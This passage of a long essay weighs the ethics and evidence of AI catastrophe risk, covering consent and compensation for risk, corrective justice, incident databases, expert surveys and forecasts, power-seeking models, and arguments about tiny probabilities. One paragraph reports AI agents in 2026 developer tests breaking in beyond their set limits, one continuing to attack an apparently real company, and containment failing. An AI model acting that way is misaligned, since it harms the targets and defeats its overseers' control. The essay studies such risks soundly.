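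Consent can also make a risk permissible, as when a patient agrees to surgery. Nobody can get consent from each of eight billion people, and if each of them had a veto, no new technology could go ahead. So consent to a risk on this scale would have to be collective, through governments or something like them. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, reflects this idea by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both a scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Consent matters even to people who care mainly about welfare, because the two can conflict. Cibinel argues in *Welfare and autonomy under risk* that a planner who promotes people's welfare can end up overriding a choice they all agree on, even when everyone is rational and self-interested.

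Compensation is the other usual way to make a risk acceptable. David McCarthy has argued that people should be liable for the risks they impose, whether or not harm results. At the value American agencies put on a statistical life, a developer who exposed every American to a one-in-1,000 chance of death would owe them nearly $5 trillion, more than any company could pay. Nozick observed that if some injuries cannot be compensated, a rule permitting harm only with compensation would in effect forbid them. Extinction is an extreme case of such an injury, though he was not writing about AI.

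These ideas lead to an argument that AI developers are wronging people now. On this view, developers violate the rights of everyone alive if they knowingly expose them to a substantial chance of death without consent, compensation, or a fair system that makes the risk worth bearing, even if the catastrophe never happens. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the point by comparing developing systems that carry such a risk to playing Russian roulette with the whole human race.

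The argument is strongest against developers who believe their own warnings. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is far above any risk people normally impose on strangers without asking, so a developer who accepts it cannot compare the risk to that of lighting a stove. If Gary Marcus is right to dismiss the danger, present systems expose nobody to extinction, but someone who built them believing that they did would still be acting recklessly. Developers can reply that AI will cure diseases and that slowing it down would leave dying people without those cures. Hansson's condition counts such benefits only if they go to the people who bear the risk, so a cure for a patient in Boston does not by itself justify endangering a farmer in Niger. The weakest reply is that a rival would build the system anyway, since a hired killer is still guilty even if somebody else would have taken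 the job.

None of this makes documented harms less serious. A police force that adopts unreliable face matching also imposes a risk, and residents can object to it on the same grounds before anyone is jailed. Rights bear mainly on what police forces and AI companies may do, and so on what the law should forbid. They are much less useful to a charity deciding what to fund. A right not to be endangered requires others not to endanger me, but it does not follow that a foundation must fund whichever project prevents the most violations. Nozick explicitly rejected that inference, and called the goal of minimising total rights violations a "utilitarianism of rights."

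### What wrongdoers owe their victims

If you owe a neighbour $100, giving $100 to a malaria charity does not settle the debt, even if the charity would do far more good with it. Corrective justice, an idea that goes back to Aristotle, holds that a wrongful injury creates a debt of this kind. The legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib stresses that the duty ties two particular parties together, so the wrongdoer must repair the loss for the person who suffered it. On this view, after charging welfare recipients false debts, the Australian government could not have made amends by spending the refunds on hospitals.

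This is why repair does not belong on a list of good causes ranked by cost-effectiveness. The law also treats compensation separately from prevention. *Efficient Ethical Principles for Making Fatal Choices* contrasts damages for personal injury, which courts set afterwards to match the victim's own loss, with the values that governments use for public health, which are averages for large groups set before anyone is hurt.

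Compensation, the most familiar form of repair, is of little use to people who never learn that an algorithm harmed them. Authorities can also make companies give up what they gained. In December 2023, after Rite Aid's facial recognition had wrongly marked customers as shoplifters, the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain from using the technology for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any models built from them. Destroying a model takes away what the company gained and prevents it from causing more harm, but does little for shoppers whom staff have already followed or searched.

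In "Algorithmic Reparation" (2021), Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang criticise attempts to make algorithms neutral, arguing that a neutral system in an unequal society preserves the inequality. They want designers to build systems that actively redress historical injustice, and to abandon some systems altogether. A lender following this approach might not only remove race from its model but also direct more credit to neighbourhoods where banks once refused to lend because the residents were Black. This goes beyond corrective justice in the strict sense, because the lender may not have caused the original wrong. The case for repair is clearest when a bank or government is correcting the effects of its own past conduct. Otherwise the proposal is better understood as a view about what a fair society owes its worse-off members.

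Crary (2023) objects that longtermism diverts attention from current misery and leaves the social and economic structures behind it unexamined. A duty to repair addresses that objection directly because it starts from who harmed whom. But it supports only a limited version of the view that documented harms should come first. Wrongdoers should compensate their victims before they spend money on other projects, and a government that has ruined families through a faulty system cannot excuse a failure to compensate them by arguing that AI safety research would save more lives. This duty does not apply to a research foundation that has harmed nobody.

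After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Even short of extinction, a catastrophe that killed a hundred million people would bankrupt any company responsible long before it had compensated the survivors. Companies normally take care partly because they might have to pay damages, but this gives them little reason to avoid harms beyond the point at which they would be ruined. So where a harm is too large to repair, whatever duties developers have must apply before it occurs, as duties to test, to contain or to refrain from building.

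The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using smaller accidents to restore some of the missing deterrence. Suppose an AI system causes $1 million of damage in an incident that had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. Under such a rule, a court could add roughly $1 billion in punitive damages, the expected cost of the disaster that did not happen. A strict believer in corrective justice would object that the victim has lost only $1 million. The extra $1 billion is meant to deter, and setting it requires an estimate of how close the accident came to disaster. Still, the rule would let a court respond to a documented harm in a way that could also discourage catastrophic risks.

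### Caring less about the far future

The view that we owe more to people we have harmed than to strangers is one instance of a wider idea that our relationships affect how much we owe people. Riedener considers whether this idea can defeat longtermism in his 2025 chapter *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*. He thinks debts, friendship and gratitude are too weak to do so. We owe a good deal even to complete strangers, so saving quadrillions of them would outweigh almost any special tie. Discounting the future by 0.01 percent a year would change the result, since our interests would then count over 10^43 times as much as those of people living a million years from now. But Riedener thinks time itself gives us no reason to discount. For example, if the universe froze tonight for a thousand years, you would have just as much reason to buy your partner a birthday present.

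He therefore looks for reasons to care less about people in the far future than about strangers alive now. He assumes that a good life consists of various goods, such as friendship and achievement, and that life in a million years will be so different that we cannot know what its goods will be. He thinks it is inauthentic to act for the sake of values one cannot appreciate, and compares this to a woman teaching Zen although she finds meditation tedious and does not understand the philosophy.

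Riedener's second reason concerns meaning. A sperm donor and a mother may both have contributed to a daughter's happy life, but the daughter's life adds more meaning to the mother's life than to the donor's, because the mother's care and character shaped it. Someone who funds AI safety today would be connected to people in a million years in much the same way as the donor is to the daughter, but even more loosely. He concludes that we should sometimes put our contemporaries first, however many future people are at stake.

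The argument has less force for governments than for individuals. A person can reasonably refuse to organise a whole life around distant strangers, but an official dividing a budget is not choosing what will make their own life meaningful. The Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* describes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that our present projects draw much of their meaning from the belief that people will live after us. If Scheffler is right, preventing extinction also protects the meaning of present lives. Riedener similarly accepts that we may care about humanity's survival for reasons that don't depend on the number of future people, but he doubts that such reasons would outweigh all nearer concerns.

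Riedener's argument does not weaken the case for protecting people alive today, whose friendships and ambitions we understand well. He thinks the United States should spend more on AI safety and keep helping Ukrainians for their own sake.

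## How reliable the probabilities of AI catastrophe are

Applying most of the moral theories above requires knowing how likely the harms are. Whether developers wrong the public by endangering it depends partly on how great the danger is, and a prioritarian planner has to know the odds before refusing a gamble. For documented harms, some of the numbers come from counting cases. Nobody can count AI catastrophes, so people estimate the chance of one, and their estimates of the chance of extinction range from below half a percent to well above 10 percent.

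### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database is an open collection of cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Editors check each submission by hand. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field, the database added 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. By late November 2026, the database's *Large language model developers* page included an incident numbered 1836. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses software to find incidents in news reports in many languages. It therefore finds more, with a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026. At the start of December, its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,500 entries.

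Neither total measures how much harm AI does, because every record counts once, however severe the harm. One record that the AI Incident Database added this summer covers a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. Another covers software that skipped or misread names at a college graduation in Arizona. The Dutch benefits scandal, with roughly 40,000 recognised victims, is also a single record.

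The records also reflect the editors' interests. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that fake videos around Kosovo's election led him to search past local press coverage, which produced a long run of Kosovan incidents. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Some cases are added late. Maryland police allegedly arrested Kimberlee Williams on a false face match in 2021, but the database did not add her case until 2026. Harms that nobody notices or reports are never recorded, and job applicants may never learn that a program marked them down.

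The OECD's total is also too high because it includes hazards, meaning harms that might happen. Its entries for 1 December include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could cause a collapse in asset prices, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. Even when a harm is real, experts disagree about how bad it was. Two reviewers independently rated the severity of ten incidents for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

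Rising incident counts could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists report more of what goes wrong. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. To turn a count into a probability, one would need to know how often people used the same kind of system without harm, and neither database records that. For example, Angela Lipps was wrongfully arrested after a face search, but nobody knows how likely a given search is to lead to a wrongful arrest.

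### Base rates and models

An insurer works out the chance of a car crash from the frequency of past crashes, known as a base rate. No AI catastrophe has happened, and what that implies about the risk depends on how many opportunities one counts. Under a rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace, if something has not happened in *n* years, the chance of it happening next year is 1/(*n* + 2). If the count starts with ChatGPT's release four years ago, the chance is 17 percent. If it starts with the workshop that founded the field in 1956, the chance is 1.4 percent, and if it starts with the first humans, 300,000 years ago, it is 0.0003 percent. Most of those years are weak evidence, because no AI system existed that could have caused a catastrophe.

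A model instead breaks the catastrophe into steps and multiplies their probabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report on the danger that AI systems will seek power, looking ahead to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act by themselves (65 percent).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. Systems that pursue the intended aims are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use (40 percent).
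4. Some of the flawed systems seek power over people in high-impact ways (65 percent).
5. This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power (40 percent).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplied together, they give about 5 percent, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Most of the dispute concerns steps 3 to 5. With the other steps unchanged, giving each of these three a probability of 10 percent would make the overall estimate 0.05 percent, while giving each 80 percent would make it 25 percent, about 500 times higher. The model helps people see where they disagree, but its inputs are still opinions.

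Growiec and Prettner build up their probability of doom from four components. As far as they know, nobody has asked experts to estimate any of the four, so they made rough guesses that fit published totals. One set of guesses gives 0.38 percent, which a group of skilled forecasters had reached without the model. These guesses show what someone who accepts that figure could believe about each component, but they are not evidence that the figure is right.

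### Asking AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked 1,321 of them for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high figures. They asked other respondents for the chance of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10 percent. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the wording must have moved the median by at least 5 percentage points.

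The estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the audience of an event at Harvard was asked a similar question beforehand, the median answer fell in the 40 to 60 percent range. People who choose to spend an evening on the subject are presumably more worried than most. The organisers also offered ranges to pick from, whereas Grace's respondents wrote in their own numbers.

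*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining things such as power would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Learning the arguments may make people worry more, or worried people may be more likely to read them, and a single survey can't show which.

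### The Delphi study of 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then revise their answers. The study included 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

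The study covered 24 risks, including discrimination, loss of privacy, weapons, and AI systems that pursue unintended goals, which makes it one of the few attempts to put familiar harms and possible catastrophes on one scale. For each risk within their expertise, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was by September 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new safeguards, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

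Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The five with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
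| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

With mitigations, the panel still put environmental harm at 12 percent, inequality and unemployment at 11 percent, and all 24 risks above 5 percent. Critics of extinction talk also worry about several of the worst risks, such as concentrated power and false information, so the panel's answers don't divide neatly between the two camps.

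The percentages depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The study's definition covers more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale harm to things like democracy and privacy. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $14.2 million, which makes $100 billion equivalent to about 7,000 deaths, so the financial threshold is about 140 times lower than the threshold for deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot showed that some AI risks already cost more than that every year.

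Even the higher figure may be fairly easy to reach over five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) cites nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion, though AI plays a part in only some of it. An expert who gave cyberattacks and weapons a 20 percent chance of catastrophe could have been thinking of a very expensive run of fraud or of an engineered plague. Saeri and colleagues concede that experts may have been thinking of different kinds of harm, and that the harm from an authoritarian regime nobody could remove might be closer to that of 100 million deaths than to that of one million. Readers can easily mistake such probabilities for forecasts of extinction, particularly since writers on both sides use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably,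 as Swoboda and colleagues point out.

The 24 figures also do not add up to one overall risk, and the panel did not estimate the combined chance. With a 5 percent chance of catastrophe from each risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71 percent if all the risks were independent, but 5 percent if they were all routes to the same event.

The answers may also be too high. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 20 percent of them completed the survey, while others volunteered. Experts rated only their own fields, which may be the ones that worry them most. Oddly, every risk stayed above 5 percent even with mitigations, including the three that concern discrimination and toxic content. People who have to divide points among five boxes may put a few in each. Saeri and colleagues say that the experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes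 are, so the study is better evidence of which risks worry specialists than of how likely any catastrophe is.

### Forecasting tournaments and panels

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, brought specialists together with superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy on short-range questions. The 169 participants made forecasts, argued with one another and could earn rewards for persuading others as well as for accuracy. The median forecasts for the period to 2100 were:

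| Event | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |

Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reports that months of argument hardly brought the two groups closer. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a more intensive follow-up in 2023, in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were very concerned. The sceptics typically put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around one in a thousand and the concerned group at around one in five, and neither group changed its estimate much.

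The natural way to choose between the specialists' and superforecasters' estimates is to check their forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. On AI, the specialists were less wrong. They gave an 8.6 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3 percent; AI reached it in July 2025. This is a weak reason to suspect that the superforecasters' extinction estimate is too low, since someone can foresee rapid progress and still expect people to control it.

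In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel for the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert estimate was 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100 if AI progress is slow. The estimates rise to 1 percent and 10 percent if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that case, AI accounts for about two-thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe from any cause.

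The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Experts gave it a 62 percent chance by 2050 and, if it happens by then, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. These imply a chance of roughly 16 percent by 2031. That is lower than the 21.5 percent the Delphi panel gave for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, even though the Delphi definition sets a much higher threshold for deaths. The comparison is rough, because the Delphi definition also covers damage to democracy and its figures are means, which high answers pull upwards. Still, it is another sign that the Delphi figures are too high.

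Forecasting organizations can also misreport what they have measured. In an earlier round, panelists predicted what share of the panel would later say that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented these answers as the probability of each kind of progress, and corrected this after readers objected in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

### The case against using these numbers

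In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that none of the three ways to justify a probability works for existential risk from AI. Forecasters have no set of similar past events to generalise from, and no accepted theory of the kind used to calculate an asteroid's path. That leaves personal judgement, and they think governments should not restrict people's freedom based on a guess, even a skilled one.

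Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster's record on ordinary questions is little evidence of skill at estimating very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1 percent chance and another gives it 0.01 percent. If it doesn't happen, the evidence favours the second forecaster by a ratio of only 1.01 to 1, so it would take hundreds of such questions to tell which of them was better. Extinction can happen only once, so no one can test forecasters on repeated cases of it. Narayanan and Kapoor still favour government policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

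Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, attacks the reasoning behind the high estimates instead. Many of them rest on instrumental convergence, and Thorstad separates three claims that writers often run together:

- Power would help an AI system achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of AI systems would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

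The first claim is plausible, but the others do not follow from it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Most people who want some money or influence do not want to rule the world. The third claim requires showing that AI systems will barely care about what they destroy.

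The usual evidence is that AI systems sometimes learn the wrong goal. One system learned to collect keys when its trainers wanted it to open chests. Thorstad replies that such cases mostly involve very simple systems, and that modern language models understand moral instructions far better. He told GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its experiments. It refused, for the right reasons. He also argues that theorems about power-seeking do not establish the third claim. His paper gives people who relied on these arguments good reason to lower the probabilities of Carlsmith's later steps. It doesn't show that the third claim is false, and it doesn't cover the risk that people might use AI to make a biological weapon, which Swoboda and colleagues describe as a separate path to extinction.

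The break-ins that AI agents carried out during developers' tests in 2026 weaken Thorstad's reply, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and act differently during a long task. According to the AI Incident Database, a model in one Anthropic test kept attacking a company after recognising that the company was probably real. The break-ins also show that developers' containment can fail. But the developers had given these agents hacking tasks, and the agents went beyond the limits set for them. Nothing suggests that any of them was trying to gain lasting power over people. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar tests ended without trouble.

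How much such evidence should change an estimate depends on how much more likely the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if one is not. If the break-ins are twice as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe, they double the odds of catastrophe, which raises a 0.4 percent estimate to 0.8 percent and a 3 percent estimate to just under 6 percent. For a superforecaster at 0.4 percent to reach the specialists' original 3 percent, the break-ins would have to be nearly eight times as likely. They are a reason for everyone to worry more, but sceptics and pessimists can both accept that and still disagree widely about the probability.

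### Acting before the evidence is complete

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell object to the wider demand that AI policy wait for strong evidence. They note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research in order to delay regulation. They also argue that the existing evidence on AI is lopsided, because companies control much of the information about their own systems and researchers find it easier to study harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. Governments that act only on this evidence will therefore neglect unprecedented dangers.

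They propose laws that produce evidence, with 15 aims that include incident reporting, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. This answers much of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because a duty to report incidents is useful whether the chance of extinction is 0.01 percent or 10 percent. It would also improve the incident databases, which now depend heavily on journalists. The proposal does less to justify costly restrictions such as a ban on training larger models, because the case for those depends much more on how big the risk is.

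The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, and governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. If the harm is extinction, waiting is the worse mistake, since a legislature can repeal a bad testing rule. But not every early measure is easy to undo, and the dilemma doesn't help governments choose which alleged dangers deserve early action. It also doesn't arise for harms that people have already been warned about, such as those of Australia's Robodebt scheme, which went ahead despite legal advice against it.

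### How much the disagreement matters

The sums are simple if we treat the catastrophe as killing everyone alive today:

- At 0.4 percent, roughly the superforecasters' estimate, 8,000,000,000 × 0.004 = 32 million expected deaths.
- At 3 percent, the specialists' estimate, 8,000,000,000 × 0.03 = 240 million.
- At 10 percent, the low end of Evan Hubinger's estimate, 800 million.

Even the lowest figure is enormous, so the dispute between superforecasters and specialists doesn't decide whether the problem deserves any attention. But the value of a programme depends on how far it lowers the risk, and people's guesses about that vary even more. Suppose a $10 billion programme removes either 1 percent of whatever risk there is or a thousandth of that share:

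| Total risk | Deaths averted if the programme removes 1% of the risk | Deaths averted if it removes 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 320,000 | 320 |
| 3% | 2,400,000 | 2,400 |
| 10% | 8,000,000 | 8,000 |

The programme's benefit is 25 times larger on the highest estimate of the total risk than on the lowest, but 1,000 times larger on the optimistic view of the programme than on the pessimistic one. At $14.2 million per life, the programme has to avert about 700 deaths to be worth its cost. If it removes 1 percent of the risk, it is easily worth its cost on every estimate. If it removes 0.001 percent, it is still worth its cost on two of the estimates, but not on the superforecasters'. Someone who is sceptical about the danger but trusts the programme should therefore be keener to fund it than someone who is alarmed but thinks it will achieve almost nothing.

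Few of the surveys and forecasts ask how much a given measure would reduce the risk. The Delphi panel thought pragmatic mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5 percent to 12 percent, but Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the mitigations vague, so nobody can say what they would cost or include. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 10 percent risk by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow. These figures don't show that slowing AI down would remove four-fifths of the risk. Progress may turn out slow because the technology is harder to improve than expected, and a world like that could differ in many ways from one in which governments had held back a technology that was ready to advance. Saeri and colleagues suggest a further Delphi study on which mitigations work and how practical they are, which would be more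 useful for dividing a budget than another estimate of the total risk.

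## Whether a small chance of an enormous loss should dominate

Even if experts agreed on how much a programme would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe, people could still disagree about how to weigh that reduction against a certain benefit. Under expected value, a programme that will almost certainly achieve nothing can still rank above one that is certain to do good, and the larger the possible loss, the smaller the programme's chance of success can be.

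### Pascal's mugging

A thought experiment called Pascal's mugging tests how far this reasoning can go. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. Bostrom later made it a dialogue in which a mugger offers the mathematician Blaise Pascal a bargain. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his word. The mugger wants Pascal's wallet, which is worth about one happy day to him, and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal's expected gain is

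1,000 quadrillion × (1 ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 happy days.

In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, Pascal can find no mistake in the mugger's expected-value calculation. Assigning the promise a lower probability does not help him, because the mugger can promise more. Yudkowsky's post *Pascal's Mugging* explains why the promised payoff might grow faster than its probability falls. Under some formal versions of Occam's razor, a hypothesis's probability depends on how briefly it can be described, and a short description can specify a gigantic number.

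Hiller and Hasan, in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue that Pascal can disregard the offer if many equally unlikely possibilities balance it, such as a stranger who would reward him just as richly for keeping his wallet. This argument works against the mugger, because his story is no more credible than its opposite. It is less useful where the evidence favours one side, as most people who work on AI safety think it does for AI risk.

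### The devil's bargains

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the problem does not depend on trusting a stranger. You are dying, and you hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for another ticket that gives ten years but has a 0.1 percent chance of failing. He then offers a hundred years at slightly worse odds, and so on:

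| Deal | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each swap looks worthwhile because the new ticket offers a much larger prize at a slightly lower probability, but anyone who accepts every swap will almost certainly die that night. You could accept this result and be a fanatic. You could refuse one of the swaps because no increase in the prize, however large, would make up for the tiny cut in its probability, a position Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Or you could say that every ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. That means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

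Timidity looks less sensible when applied to a case. Suppose a planner thinks that a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9 percent chance of saving any number. Now change the first option so that it saves ten times as many people in 99 of every 100 cases where it pays off, and 999 people in the remaining case. That is surely an improvement. After 1,000 such changes, each multiplying by ten in the same 99 cases and subtracting one in the other, the option has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves no one. To keep the original judgment, the planner must either deny that one of these changes was an improvement or give up transitivity.

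### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) compares two ways a donor could spend $2,000. Buying bednets would certainly save one life. Funding research on running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the distant future, has perhaps a one-in-10^100 chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson's intuition favours the bednets, but he thinks people should distrust their intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance.

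He then argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences. Suppose that some certain good beats a tiny chance of any prize, however large. If a much smaller certain good would lose to the same tiny chance of some prize, then multiplying all the stakes by the same number can reverse the ranking, even though the probabilities and the relative sizes of the stakes stay the same. If even the smallest certain good would win, then there are two probabilities, arbitrarily close together, such that a trivial benefit at the higher one is no worse than an astronomical benefit at the lower one. Nobody could estimate probabilities precisely enough to follow such a rule.

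His other main argument concerns events that nobody can now affect. If extra happy lives are worth less the more of them there have already been, then whether to fund a project today could depend on how many people flourished in ancient Egypt. It seems absurd that a charity should have to consult Egyptologists before deciding. Other philosophers have attacked this argument, and Wilkinson defends it in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

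Wilkinson also argues, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, that our evidence may support such a wide spread of extremely good and extremely bad futures that their probability-weighted average is undefined. Expected value would then rank no real option, including the bednets, above any other. This is a serious problem for using expected value over the whole future, though it does not affect calculations that count only the 8 billion people alive now.

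### Ignoring small chances or capping value

The philosopher Bradley Monton thinks we should ignore sufficiently small probabilities, a view he named Nicolausian discounting after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. He thinks the threshold for ignoring them is subjective within reason. The French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, and the philosopher Condorcet proposed one in 144,768.

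Thresholds cause trouble when people apply them to each small risk separately. By the rough estimate in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, crossing a British road without looking carries about an eight-in-a-million risk of injury. Buffon's threshold would let you ignore that risk, but someone who crossed this way once a day for sixty years would have about a 16 percent chance of injury.

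Discounting also breaks down when every outcome is improbable. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, each result falls below Buffon's threshold, so nothing would be left to consider. Tail discounting avoids this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise version of discounting leads either back to fanatical verdicts or to circular preferences. The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* that a trader could lead followers of tail discounting through a series of swaps that leaves them worse off for certain.

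Another approach is to limit how valuable any outcome can be. If nothing could be worth more than 10 billion lives, a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of it would be worth at most a millionth of a life, too little to justify giving the mugger anything. The drawback is that the right choice now would depend, strangely, on what happened in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas also doubt that there is a limit on badness, since another year of misery does not seem to matter less because many came before it. Even if a limit is plausible, one high enough to give full weight to the deaths of everyone alive would barely weaken the case for AI safety based on people alive today.

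### Risk aversion

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks it can be rational to give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates her theory with a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one reserve she will certainly see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. She can expect to see more species on average at the second reserve, 50, but choosing the first seems reasonable.

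Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible gain, after a function *r* has adjusted the probability of getting it. With two outcomes,

value = worst outcome + *r*(*p*) × (best outcome − worst outcome).

If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the second reserve is worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25, and the first is still worth 49. This weighting does not protect anyone from the mugger. It counts a one-in-a-million chance as one in a trillion, but a large enough prize can still make the gamble worth taking.

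If extinction is the worst outcome, risk aversion makes preventing it more urgent. Suppose survival is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and the chance of extinction is 1 percent. The prospect is worth 99 by expected value but about 98 by the risk-weighted formula (0.99² × 100), so removing the danger adds about 2 rather than 1.

Pettigrew shows that the same theory can turn longtermism against itself, because extinction may not be the worst outcome. Humanity could survive for a billion years in misery. He compares a charity that works to prevent extinction with an imaginary one that works for a painless end to the human species, and uses *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, a moderate degree of risk aversion:

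| Future | Value | Probability | Weight after the risk adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 7 million |

The happy future outweighs the miserable one by 100 to 1 in expected value, but after the adjustment the miserable one outweighs the happy one by nearly 5 to 1. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, so the theory favours the imaginary charity.

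The result holds for any initial probability of extinction, but it reverses if the happy future is worth more than about two and a half times what Pettigrew assumed. It can also reverse if the first charity improves the future as well as prolonging it. Pettigrew says he does not know what to conclude, and many readers will take the argument as a reason to reject one of its premises. The argument does not apply to people who want to stop AI from killing those alive today, because their case does not depend on billion-year futures.

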